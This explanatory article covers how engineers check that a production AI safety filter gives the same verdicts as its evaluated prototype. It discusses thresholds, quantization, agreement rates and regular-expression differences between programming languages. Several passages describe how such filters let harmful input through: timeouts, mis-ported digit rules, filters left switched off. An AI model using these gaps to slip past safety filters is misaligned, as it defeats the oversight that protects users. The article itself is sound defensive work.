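# Verifying that a deployed safety filter behaves like its reference version

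## The filter, its reference version and its deployed version

A safety filter, or guardrail, is a program that reads the messages going into an AI system, or the responses coming out, and decides whether to allow, block or flag each one. Companies use these filters on chat assistants to stop, for example, requests for help building a weapon, or responses that give such help. The filter's final decision on a message or response is its *verdict*.

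Research teams usually build and evaluate a filter as a prototype. Because the prototype would be too slow or expensive for real traffic, engineers then rewrite it in a faster programming language, compress its model and run the result on different software and hardware. The *reference version* is the executable prototype, with fixed weights, code and settings, whose behaviour somebody evaluated and approved. The *deployed version* is the implementation that handles real traffic, along with everything around it that affects the verdict. Verifying the deployed version means gathering evidence that it gives the same verdicts as the reference version, or differs by no more than the people responsible agreed beforehand to accept.

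### Rules, classifiers and guard models

The simplest filters are rules. A word list blocks any message that contains one of its terms. A regular expression matches any text that fits a pattern, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. Hash matching computes a short fingerprint of a file and looks it up in a table of fingerprints of known harmful material. *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, written by Radwan and Deschamps for the network company Cloudflare, describes keyword lists as useful for precise subjects but easy to get around because they ignore context. Rules are still used because they suit data with a fixed format. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, describe a filter that also looks for personal data, using pattern-matching rules to find phone and card numbers and a neural network mainly for names and addresses.

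A classifier returns a number instead of a match. The classifiers trained for *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) all end in a classification head, a last layer that condenses the network's internal representation of the text, followed by a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Such models can be small. One version of GLiNER Guard has 145 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes 0.019 seconds to process a request on a data-centre graphics processor. WildGuard, a filter with 7 billion weights, takes 0.744 seconds.

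WildGuard belongs to the third kind, guard models, which are language models trained further to generate a verdict as text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's Llama Guard models, the best-known family. A Llama Guard input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with their descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model generates either "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories.

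Many working filters mix these kinds, and the code that joins the pieces can matter as much as the model. In a test of address detection in Russian text, one GLiNER Guard model without post-processing reached an F1 of 0.5 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of real items found with the share of finds that are real). The model tended to mark street, city and house number separately, while the test expected one address. When a post-processing step merged the fragments, the same model reached 65.9. For a larger variant, post-processing lowered the F1 for names from 83.1 to 52.3. Anyone who compares only the models in two versions of a filter would miss effects of this size.

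### One message from text to action

A filter built around a guard model might receive the harmless message "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?"

**Normalisation.** Code first converts the text to a standard form. It may change capitals to lower case, delete invisible characters and replace several look-alike characters with a single one. Any rules usually run at this point. A word list that contained "kill" would wrongly block the message here. In this example, the list contains only longer phrases, so the message passes.

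**Template.** Code then inserts the message into a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every input. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama Guard 4. It contains the task, the hazard categories and the conversation, each of the last two enclosed in a pair of tags, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The tags are ordinary text, but the marks for the start of the prompt and the end of a turn are special symbols with their own entries in the model's vocabulary. The user's message must always be present, while the assistant's response must be included when the filter checks that response and left out when it checks the user's message. Small errors are easy to make at this stage. For example, Meta's page has "according to our safety policy" in the template and "according our safety policy" in the worked example, so two developers who copied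 the page exactly could send the model different inputs.

**Tokens.** A *token* is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. A program called a tokenizer replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives only these numbers. A common word such as "process" may be one token, while an odd spelling of it may be three or four.

**Model.** The network turns the token numbers into vectors, multiplies them by its weights layer after layer, and outputs one number, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. To get probabilities, the software applies softmax: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

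**Score.** The *score* is the number that the model assigns to an input. In Llama Guard's vocabulary "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so Inan and colleagues can read a score off the probability of the first token that the model generates. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for a later version, describes the same method. Suppose that for the laptop message "unsafe" has a logit of 14.1 and "safe" one of 16.3. If all other tokens are too improbable to matter, the score *s* satisfies

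$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} = 14.1 - 16.3 = -2.2,$$

which gives a score of about 0.10. The quantity on the left is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "unsafe" and the probability of "safe".

**Threshold.** The *threshold* is the score from which the filter blocks. With a threshold of 0.5, the laptop message passes. The distance between score and threshold matters a good deal for everything that follows, and log-odds are the natural unit for it, because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1: the step from 0.99 to 0.999 looks tiny but corresponds to a change in log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. The *margin* of an input with score *s* under threshold *t* is therefore

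$$m = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The filter blocks a message when its margin is zero or positive. The laptop message has a margin of −2.2 with a threshold of 0.5, and about −0.8 with a threshold of 0.2. A deployed version that shifts this message's log-odds by 0.3 in either direction still allows it. An upward shift of the same size would block a message with a margin of −0.1.

Developers set thresholds differently. *FlexGuard* (2026) scores risk from 0 to 100 and blocks inputs that score at least 20, 40 or 60, depending on how strict the operator wants to be. *Beyond Red-Teaming* gives two thresholds for each classifier. One maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of harmful inputs blocked) and specificity (the share of harmless inputs allowed). The other, "pessimistic" threshold equals the lowest score among all known harmful examples, so that the classifier blocks all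 of them. With the pessimistic threshold, at least one harmful example has a margin of exactly zero. If the deployed version scores that example even slightly lower, the result is a *missed block*, an input that only the reference version blocks.

A threshold can also change while the model stays the same. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a filter for Bangla that, in the published experiments, refuses prompts that score 0.43 or higher, sends others to review if the classifier is too uncertain, and allows the rest. A separate "deployment profile" lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35, so a prompt that scores 0.40 is refused only under that profile.

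Some filters have no usable score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) covers a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and 99.8 percent of its scores are 0 or 1. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper, a layer of code around the model, that returns no score and treats an input as unsafe whenever the generated text contains the word "unsafe". If the software always picks the more probable of "safe" and "unsafe", this is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. A team that evaluated its prototype with a threshold of 0.2 and then deployed it through such a wrapper would let through every input that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

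**Action.** The surrounding system then acts on the verdict. Cloudflare's product runs Llama Guard 3 and lets customers write rules that log or block prompts by category. It also has a hard limit of two seconds per analysis, after which it uses whichever detections have finished, as Radwan and Deschamps explain. An unsafe prompt can therefore pass because the model was slow, and a prototype may not have this time limit. Traffic may also bypass the model entirely. An internal setting kept Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers off its contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

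### How a model stores its numbers

Computers store weights and intermediate results as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent bits determine a format's range and the mantissa bits its precision, as *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) explains. The 32-bit format FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16, with 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, and BF16, with 8 and 7. *ZipServ* (2026) calls BF16 the de facto standard for running language models. With seven mantissa bits, BF16 can represent numbers between 1 and 2 only in steps of 1/128, so 1.003 becomes 1. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025), which concerns search systems, describes how this kind of rounding turns different probabilities into ties. The largest BF16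 number below 1 is about 0.996, and a filter that kept its scores in this format would store 0.9965 and 0.9975 as the same number. Because every addition rounds, the order in which a processor adds numbers can also change the result, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates with short sums.

*Quantization* goes further and stores the weights, or the values passing between layers, in fewer bits. In a simple 8-bit scheme, a group of weights shares one scale, and the software stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127. If the largest weight in the group is 0.635, the scale is 0.635/127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.0123 divided by the scale is 2.46, which rounds to 2, so the model computes with 2 × 0.005 = 0.010 instead. Quantization saves memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes in BF16 and would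 take half that with every weight in 8 bits. Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a guard model for phones, goes down to 4 bits. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that quantization can measurably affect accuracy on tasks near decision boundaries. For a filter, the inputs near the decision boundary are the ones with small margins.

### The running example

A company's prototype filter might be a Python program that loads a guard model with BF16 weights and judges one message at a time. The production version might be written in Rust, which is compiled into machine instructions before it runs. It would use 8-bit weights and serve many requests at once. Both versions would have a threshold of 0.5.

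| Stage | Reference version | Deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation and rules | Python's text and regular-expression libraries | Rust libraries, with the rules ported by hand |
| Template | Built by the prototype's own code | Rebuilt in the new code |
| Tokens | Tokenizer from the research software | Tokenizer inside the serving software |
| Weights | BF16 | 8-bit integers |
| Computation | One message at a time, on the research team's processor | Many messages together, on whatever processors the service has |
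| Score | Computed from the two logits | Whatever the serving software returns |
| Threshold | 0.5, in the code | 0.5, in a configuration file |
| Action | Writes the verdict to a results file | Blocks, logs or lets through, under a time limit |

Each part of this has real counterparts. Krasnov and Galicer, in *How we built the most efficient inference engine for Cloudflare’s network*, call Python a great language for prototyping but explain why Cloudflare wrote its own inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs it on requests, in Rust. Cloudflare had been running vLLM, which is written in Python. The new engine processes requests in batches because fetching the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, and one fetch can serve many requests. They tested it with a general language model rather than a filter. Flakstad, OneZero-Y and colleagues, in *From Monolithic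 to Modular*, describe a router whose filters run in Rust inside a service written in Go. These filters are classifiers for personal data and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). The speed gains can make rewriting worthwhile. Minko and colleagues served 148 requests a second with their compact filter under PyTorch, the usual research software, and 194 under TensorRT, which compiles a model for one make of processor.

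Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, argue from experiments on a general language model that rows of the table other than the fourth also affect the model's behaviour. The weights that people use to describe a trained model don't fully determine its behaviour, because different programs running the same weights obtain different probabilities for the next token. On their account, a checkpoint, the saved file of weights, behaves like several slightly different models depending on where it runs.

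### Written policy and executable prototype

When engineers check a safety filter against its specification, "specification" can mean either the written policy, which sets out what the filter should block, or the executable prototype.

The written policy expresses what people want, but it leaves many cases open. Llama Guard's category for specialized advice covers financial, medical and legal advice. The model card for Llama Guard 3 adds responses that present dangerous activities or objects as safe, but the longer category description on Meta's prompt-format page omits them. A response that calls an old ladder safe to climb might therefore violate one version of the policy and not the other, and applying the model card's version still requires judging whether the ladder is dangerous. The policy text is also part of a guard model's input, so an edit meant only to clarify it can change the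 model's scores.

The reference version returns a verdict for any input, including inputs its developers never imagined, so the deployed version's verdict can always be compared with it. This makes it a practical standard, though it has errors of its own. On Meta's own test of English responses, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1 percent of the unsafe ones and flagged 4.0 percent of the safe ones. In the other languages tested, it caught 80.5 percent of the unsafe ones. A perfect copy would miss the same fifth of unsafe responses in those languages, while a less faithful copy might happen to block some of them. Each of those would be a *new block*, an input that only the deployed version blocks. It should count as a disagreement even though the block is correct under the policy, because nobody evaluated the change that produced it, and the same change may have made the filter miss other unsafe inputs.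 A team that wants the improvement can make it in the reference version and evaluate again.

The deployed version should match the reference version so that published results apply to it. If the two give the same verdict on every item of a test, every figure that depends only on verdicts, such as the 93.1 percent above, is the same for both. Without that match, the figure describes only the combination of weights, code and hardware that was tested. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that, for quantized models in general, a label such as INT4 does not identify a single model, because the quantization method, the layers left unquantized, the engine version and the hardware can all vary. It recommends that an operator approve a model only for the toolchain, hardware and tasks measured. Figures that depend on the scores themselves need a closer match. For example, Meta also reports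 the area under Llama Guard 3's precision–recall curve, which depends on how the scores rank the test items. Two versions can agree on every verdict at one threshold but rank those items differently.

An operator often cannot repeat the original evaluation on the deployed version. Meta's figures, for example, come from an internal test set that a company downloading the model does not have. But the company can run both versions on its own traffic and count how often their outputs differ, without labels showing which messages are harmful.

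## How agreement between two filters is measured

A company that runs both versions of its filter on the same messages must first decide what counts as the same result. The strictest standard, bit-identical output, requires both versions to return exactly the same score for every input. A looser standard accepts scores that differ by no more than a set amount. The company can also ignore scores and require identical verdicts, or compare only aggregate rates, such as the share of messages each version blocks.

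### Four levels of sameness

| Level | What follows from it | What it leaves open | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | All the other levels, if the threshold and later code also match | Nothing about the inputs compared | Full-precision scores from both versions |
| Scores within a tolerance | Identical verdicts on inputs with margins larger than the tolerance | Verdicts near the threshold | Scores from both versions |
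| Identical verdicts | Equal block rates, and equal accuracy on any labelled test | Scores, and verdicts at any other threshold | Both verdicts on each input |
| Equal aggregate rates | Nothing about any single message | Which messages each version blocks | Two totals |

Two filters can meet either of the middle levels, close scores or matching verdicts, without meeting the other. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are close but give opposite verdicts, while scores of 0.55 and 0.99 are far apart but give the same verdict.

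It is easy to check whether two filters produce identical bits, but very hard to make them do so. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, calls bit-accuracy "a quite hard constraint". Both versions need the same number formats, the same order for every addition and multiplication, the same approximations for functions such as the exponential, and the same use of hardware. Hardware use matters because some processors hold intermediate results at a higher precision than memory does, so a result can change when the compiler moves a value from the processor to memory and back.

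In the running example, quantization makes identical scores an unrealistic goal. For the stages before the model, it is still reasonable to require an exact match. Normalised text, the filled-in template and the token numbers involve no rounding, so any difference there is a mistake or a deliberate change.

A natural goal for the filter as a whole is to give the same verdict as the reference version on every input. Teams can check this even when the deployed version returns no score. But some of a compressed model's verdicts will usually differ from the reference, so most teams will need to count disagreements and decide how many are acceptable.

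### Counting verdicts

Suppose both versions screen the same 10,000 messages. The reference version blocks 500 of them. The deployed version allows 40 of those 500 and blocks 40 others.

| | Deployed version blocks | Deployed version allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version blocks | *a* = 460 | *b* = 40 (missed blocks) | 500 |
| Reference version allows | *c* = 40 (new blocks) | *d* = 9,460 | 9,500 |
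| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

With *n* for the total number of messages, three rates describe the differences:

$$\text{disagreement rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{missed-block rate} = \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad \text{new-block rate} = \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) defines the disagreement rate for general language models in the same way, as the share of answers that differ from a reference implementation's, whether or not either answer is correct.

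In the example, the disagreement rate is 0.8% and the new-block rate is about 0.4%. Both versions block 5% of messages, so a dashboard that tracks the block rate would show no change. But the deployed version lets through 8% of the messages that the reference version would block, which is the missed-block rate.

The disagreement rate looks small because most messages are harmless and both versions allow them. If each version blocked 500 messages, with none in common, they would still agree on 90% of the traffic. The rate also depends on the mix of messages. On a test set where the reference version blocks half the items, the same missed-block and new-block rates would produce a disagreement rate of 4.2%.

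Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for agreement by chance. If two versions each blocked a random 5% of messages, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. The actual agreement is 99.2%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.992 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.92.$$

Many researchers use a scale on which a kappa above 0.8 is almost perfect agreement. When the two block rates are equal, 1 − κ is the missed-block rate divided by the share of messages allowed, here 0.08/0.95. A kappa of 0.92 therefore corresponds to losing about 8% of the blocks, but few readers would know that conversion. Kappa also does not distinguish missed blocks from new blocks.

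Accuracy, like the block rate, can stay flat while individual verdicts change. On a labelled test, every changed verdict either corrects an error or introduces one. Corrections and new errors offset each other in the accuracy figure, but the disagreement rate counts both. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) report that the accuracy of a reward model, which scores answers, went from 88.41% to 88.38% while 4.0% of its decisions changed. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) compared two copies of a small language model on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy got 49.5% right and the 6-bit copy 49.8%, but they gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions.

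F1 can also stay the same when the two filters block different messages. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 messages are harmful, and that the reference version blocks 450 of these plus 50 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 99% and its F1 is 90%. If all 40 missed blocks and all 40 new blocks are harmful messages, the deployed version also blocks 450 harmful and 50 harmless ones, so both figures are unchanged. But the deployed version might now let through 40 requests for help with a weapon and block 40 insults that the reference version let through.

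### From score differences to verdicts

If both versions return scores and their log-odds never differ by more than ε, their verdicts can differ only on messages where the reference version's margin is between −ε and ε. The share of messages in that band is an upper limit on the disagreement rate.

The limit can be uncomfortably high. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that 100 of the 10,000 messages have margins between −0.1 and 0.1, half of them on the blocking side. Up to 50 of the 500 blocks (10%) could then disappear, even though no score has moved by more than 0.025. An average score difference is even weaker evidence, because the average can be tiny when scores on a few messages have shifted a lot.

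A tolerance on scores, like a margin, is best set in log-odds. If a team instead allows the "safe" and "unsafe" logits to move by 0.1 each, their difference, which is the log-odds, can move by 0.2.

### The noise floor

Before comparing the two versions, a team should run the reference version twice on the same messages and count how often the results differ. This count, called the *noise floor*, can be zero for a prototype that judges one message at a time on one processor. It can be higher if additions happen in a different order from run to run, or if a time limit sometimes cuts the analysis short.

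Pape and colleagues' results show how much this can vary between programs. They ran each model twelve times, always picking the most probable token and handling one request at a time. On GPQA, a test of science questions, each model got the same score in all twelve runs with the research library transformers. With vLLM, a reasoning model with 30 billion weights averaged 69.28%, with a spread of 2.56 points. These are general language models writing long answers, in which one changed token can alter everything after it, so a filter that takes its score from the first token may be steadier. For the reasons above, equal scores also don't prove equal answers, so the noise floor has to be measured by comparing verdicts message by message.

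A perfect copy of a noisy reference version will not have a disagreement rate of zero. Suppose that the reference version blocks a certain borderline message in 90% of its runs. Two runs disagree on that message with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A deployed version that also blocks it 90% of the time will disagree with the reference version equally often. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the reference version blocks message *i*, the expected noise floor is

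$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2q_i(1-q_i).$$

A deployed version without any noise can even have a disagreement rate below the floor. For example, if it always blocks the borderline message, it disagrees with the reference version only 10% of the time. Subtracting the floor from the measured disagreement rate therefore gives only a rough idea of how much the conversion changed. The floor is more useful for checking the tolerance. If two runs of the reference version disagree on 0.3% of messages, the reference version itself would fail a tolerance of 0.1%.

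The same two runs also give a floor for missed blocks, which is the share of the first run's blocks that the second run allows. The deployed version needs its own pair of runs because it processes messages in changing batches and may be noisier than the prototype.

Khan and T use "noise floor" a little differently, to mean the 5.0% disagreement between their reference, an 8-bit copy, and the 16-bit original. Because those two copies have different weights, the same figure for a filter would count as disagreement between versions, and the team would still need to measure how often each version disagrees with itself.

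### Exact and approximate copies in aviation

Engineers who put a neural network on an aircraft face a similar task, because they train and test the model with research software and then rewrite it for an onboard computer. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee, which is writing a standard for this. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind.

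ARP6983 / ED-324 is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's 2025 presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, reports about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The first issue is to cover only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change afterwards. It leaves out information security and the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

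Public descriptions of the drafts differ on how exact the copy must be. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) write in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* that, under an earlier draft, the trained model's execution "should be exactly reproduced" on the onboard computer. Valot, Pagetti and colleagues say the later draft requires an accurate reproduction, and they consider its objectives open to interpretation. They read it as allowing a developer either to match the trained model bit for bit or to keep every output within an error margin.

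EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, takes the second approach in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. Its objectives for implementing a model don't use the terms "exact" and "approximate" replication, but they ask the developer to set "expected tolerances" for comparing the converted model's outputs with those of the trained model. For each optimisation step, the developer must then confirm that "no impact on the model behaviour is foreseen", taking those tolerances into account. An optimisation that does affect behaviour goes back to the training stage, and the developer must verify the model again. EASA (2026) has since released a Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August.

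Tolerances are meant for rounding differences, but two versions of a model can also differ in the function they compute. Gauffriau and colleagues give an example from image networks, where a layer may add a border of extra values around its input. One setting in the framework Keras adds them only on the right and bottom, while PyTorch adds them on all four sides. A literal conversion would therefore compute a different function, however precise the arithmetic. They propose writing an unambiguous description of the model between training and implementation. For a filter, this description would also have to include the exact template, the policy text and the normalisation rules.

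Valot and colleagues also show where a tolerance can come from. Suppose that a requirement limits a model's largest error to *R*, and that the trained model's largest error on the test data is *E*. If no output of the onboard version differs from the trained model's by more than ε, then

$$E_{\text{onboard}} \le E + \varepsilon,$$

so any ε up to *R* − *E* is safe on those data. The slack in the original result becomes the budget for the conversion. Other measures of quality need other formulas, and the strictest one sets the tolerance.

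One test used a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, with 4,288 test samples. The strictest measure allowed a difference of 0.008. On an onboard processor, the 32-bit version differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007. FP16 and 14-bit and 16-bit integers also passed, while BF16 and 10-bit and 12-bit integers failed. The BF16 result has little bearing on guard models, since many of them use BF16 in the reference version itself. The procedure is still useful because, once the team has derived the tolerance, the comparison needs no labels and no knowledge of the original requirements.

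Valot and colleagues check the outputs one by one, but they guarantee only overall performance on the test data. The onboard version may make different errors as long as its totals stay within the limits. They also measure the differences only on test samples, and mention a proof of the error margin as future work. Unlike an estimator of aircraft weight, a chat assistant's filter will face some users who look for messages it narrowly allows.

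### Choosing a tolerance for a filter

The budget method works for a filter if the team applies it to missed blocks. Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of unsafe responses in English and 80.5% in other languages. Suppose an operator requires at least 90% and 80%. Out of 1,000 unsafe English responses, the deployed version may miss 31 of the 931 that the reference version catches, a missed-block rate of 3.3%. Out of 1,000 in other languages, it may miss only 5 of 805, or 0.6%. A single tolerance for all languages would be too loose for those in which the filter is already weakest.

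The team uses margins to convert this budget into a tolerance for scores. It sorts the 931 caught responses by margin, from smallest to largest. If no response's log-odds move by more than the 32nd margin, the deployed version misses at most 31 of them. Valot and colleagues do something similar for classifiers in general. They compute the worst possible accuracy under a range of error margins, then find the largest margin at which that accuracy is still acceptable.

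Separate tolerances also expose failures in small groups that the overall rates can hide. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 messages are in Bangla and that the reference version blocks 15 of them. A deployed version that blocked no Bangla messages would add only 0.15 percentage points to the disagreement rate and 3 points to the overall missed-block rate. The same problem arises with harm categories. If 20 of the 500 blocks concern weapons and the deployed version misses 10 of them, the missed-block rate for weapons is 50%, though the overall rate may still be 8%.

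For the gravest categories, a team might accept no missed blocks in the test and investigate each one that occurs. For insults, it might accept a few percent. If a category has only 20 blocks, zero missed blocks is weak evidence, and a confidence bound gives a better idea of how high the true rate could be. Combinations of language and category also need checking, since a filter may work well on English weapons requests and Bangla insults but badly on Bangla weapons requests. EASA similarly asks for a model's performance to be evaluated for every pair of operating conditions.

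A new block annoys a user or interrupts legitimate work, while a missed block may help somebody cause serious harm. Suppose an operator considers a missed block 20 times as bad as a new one. The version in the verdict table, with 40 of each, has a weighted error total of 20 × 40 + 40 = 840. Another version with 5 missed blocks and 150 new ones has a total of 250, although its disagreement rate is almost twice as high, at 1.55%. An operator who chose by disagreement rate would pick the worse version. Setting separate limits on the two errors avoids this and doesn't require agreement on an exact ratio.

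The team should set all these limits before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever difference it finds. It should also repeat the comparison when the software or hardware changes. When a developer moves an approved model to a new platform, EASA expects the implementation objectives to apply again but generally lets the developer keep the evidence from training. A filter team that changes its inference engine could likewise keep the reference version's evaluation and repeat only the comparison.

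When missed blocks do more harm than extra blocks, the team can sometimes avoid them by lowering the deployed version's threshold. If the deployed version's log-odds are always within ε of the reference version's, lowering the threshold by ε in log-odds rules out missed blocks caused by score differences. Any message that the reference version blocks has deployed log-odds at most ε below the old threshold, so it still reaches the new one. With ε = 0.1, a probability threshold of 0.5 becomes about 0.475, and the deployed version may newly block messages whose reference log-odds are up to 0.2 below the old threshold. The guarantee holds only if the difference never exceeds ε for any message, and the largest difference in a test sample may be smaller than the largest in real traffic.

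## Rules and text handling rewritten in another programming language

Lowering the threshold can offset a small shift in a model's scores, but it cannot fix a rule that has stopped matching, because a rule has no score. In the running example, the team rewrites every stage that runs before the model in Rust. The two versions of these stages should produce identical output, but they may differ because programming languages define digits, letters and string length differently.

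### Regular expressions in eight languages

Regular expressions look almost the same in every language, and developers copy them freely. In a survey of 158 professional developers, *Why Aren't Regular Expressions a Lingua Franca?* (Davis, Michael and colleagues, 2021) found that 94% reused existing expressions and only 21% were confident they had never copied one from another language.

The researchers then collected 537,806 different regular expressions from 193,524 software projects in eight languages, including Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust. Five programs generated test strings, a median of 2,410 for each expression. The researchers ran every expression on its strings in each language that accepted it. For 15.4% of the expressions, at least two languages gave different results on some string. For 8.1%, the results differed on whether a string matched at all. The other differences were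 in which part of the string matched, or how the match was divided into the pieces that parentheses mark for later use.

Only the 8.1% matters for a rule that blocks a message, but a filter that blanks out card numbers can also go wrong in the other ways. Rewriting rules from one language to another would affect fewer expressions, because the figure counts disagreements between any two of the eight languages, and Java, Go and Rust mostly agreed with one another. Ordinary traffic would also expose fewer differences than strings built to probe each expression, although a user trying to get past a filter can probe it too.

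Some differences show up immediately. According to its documentation on docs.rs, Rust's usual regex library lacks look-around, which sets conditions on the text before or after a match. A rule that uses look-around won't compile, and the developer's replacement may match different text. For example, the Python rule `(?<!\d)\d{16}(?!\d)` finds sixteen digits with no further digit on either side. A natural replacement is `\b\d{16}\b`, where `\b` matches the edge of a word. The new rule misses "card4111111111111111" because letters and digits both count as word characters, so there is no edge between the "d" and the "4".

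Other rules compile in the new language but match different text. According to Python's `re` documentation, `a*+a` finds nothing in "aaaa" because `a*+` takes every "a" and cannot backtrack to leave one for the final `a`. In Davis and colleagues' tests, Rust treated the extra plus sign as ordinary repetition, which makes the rule match. A rule's meaning can also change between versions of one language. In Python 3.5, which Davis and colleagues used, `a\z` matched the letters "az". Python 3.6 made unknown escapes like `\z` an error, and Python 3.14 made `\z` match the end of the text. *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs* (2021) also found that changes of language version cause faults in regular expressions.

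More than half of the unusual behaviours that Davis and colleagues catalogued were missing from the relevant language's documentation, so reading the manuals would not have been enough to predict them all. They tested engine versions from 2019 or earlier, so individual entries may be out of date, but Çakar, Lee and Davis (2026), in *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines*, still find no common specification. They surveyed 22 engines and analysed 1,007 bugs in eleven of them. Users had reported 82% of the bugs, and 35% were semantic, such as a wrong match. They also warn that comparing dialects to find engine bugs will produce false alarms, because many differences are intended, but for a team porting a filter, those differences matter just as much as bugs.

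About 10% of the regular expressions in the 2019 experiments had a slower worst case in some languages than in others. Python's engine tries alternatives one after another and can take exponentially long on some strings, while for any given rule, Rust's takes time at most proportional to the length of the text. If a prototype stops searching a message at a time limit, the rewritten version may finish the same search and block the message.

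### A rule for sixteen digits

The simplest rule for card numbers is `\d{16}`, which matches sixteen digits in a row. In Python, `\d` matches any decimal digit in Unicode, the standard that covers the world's scripts. Rust's regex library has the same default, according to its current docs.rs page. MDN's *Character class escape* defines `\d` in JavaScript as only 0 to 9, and Go's syntax page (2012) gives the same definition. Barré, in *NET Regex*, counts 610 characters in the Unicode class, including the Arabic-Indic digits, compared with 10 in the narrower class.

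The table applies three versions of the rule to five messages, with each language's default settings.

| Message | Rule | Python text | Rust | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen digits from 0 to 9 | `\d{16}` | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Sixteen Arabic-Indic digits | `\d{16}` | Match | Match | None | None |
| Fifteen digits from 0 to 9, then one Arabic-Indic digit | `\d{16}` | Match | Match | None | None |
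| Four groups of four, separated by non-breaking spaces | `\d{4}(\s\d{4}){3}` | Match | Match | Match | None |
| Sixteen digits from 0 to 9, then a line break | `^\d{16}$` | Match | None | None | None |

Moving this rule from Python to Go would make the filter miss the last four messages. A user could get a card number through by changing a single digit. Non-breaking spaces can get in by accident when somebody copies a number from a web page. Moving the rule from a JavaScript prototype to Rust would make the filter block the second and third messages, which the prototype let through.

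In the running example, `\d` matches the same digits in Python and Rust, but `$` behaves differently. In Python, `$` matches at the very end of the text and also just before a final line break, while in Rust it matches only at the very end. The ported rule would therefore miss a card number whenever the user pressed Enter after it, and a team that checked only `\d` might not notice the problem.

What `\d` matches depends on settings as well as the language. Python restricts it to 0–9 when the pattern works on raw bytes or the ASCII option is on, and Rust has a similar switch. A Rust version that scans text would therefore block some inputs that a Python prototype scanning bytes let through. Two engines with the same definition of `\d` can also use different versions of the Unicode tables. Unicode's report on regular expressions notes that the characters with a given property may differ in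 the latest version.

The team can avoid the problem with digits by writing `[0-9]`, which means the same in all four languages. If digits in other scripts should count, the filter can convert them to 0–9 before applying that rule.

### Letters, case and accents

Python and Rust both define a word character in Unicode terms, but Python counts letters, digits and the underscore, while Rust also counts marks, a class that includes the vowel signs of Bangla. The Bangla word for bomb, বোমা, ends in one of these signs. A Python rule that looks for it as a whole word, `\bবোমা\b`, needs a word edge after the last character. Neither the vowel sign nor a space after it is a word character in Python, so there is no edge and the rule fails. The same rule works in Rust. Moving the filter from Python to Rust would therefore cause new blocks, and the team investigating them would find that its Python prototype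 had been missing the plain word.

Upper and lower case cause similar trouble. A German word list might contain "Schießpulver" (gunpowder), which people write in capitals as "SCHIESSPULVER". Python's `casefold` function turns "ß" into "ss", so a prototype that applies it to both the list and the message finds the word. Rust's regex library compares letters one to one when it ignores case, according to Debian's copy of its notes, *Unicode conformance*. A port that relies on the library's case-insensitive option therefore misses the word, because one letter can't match two.

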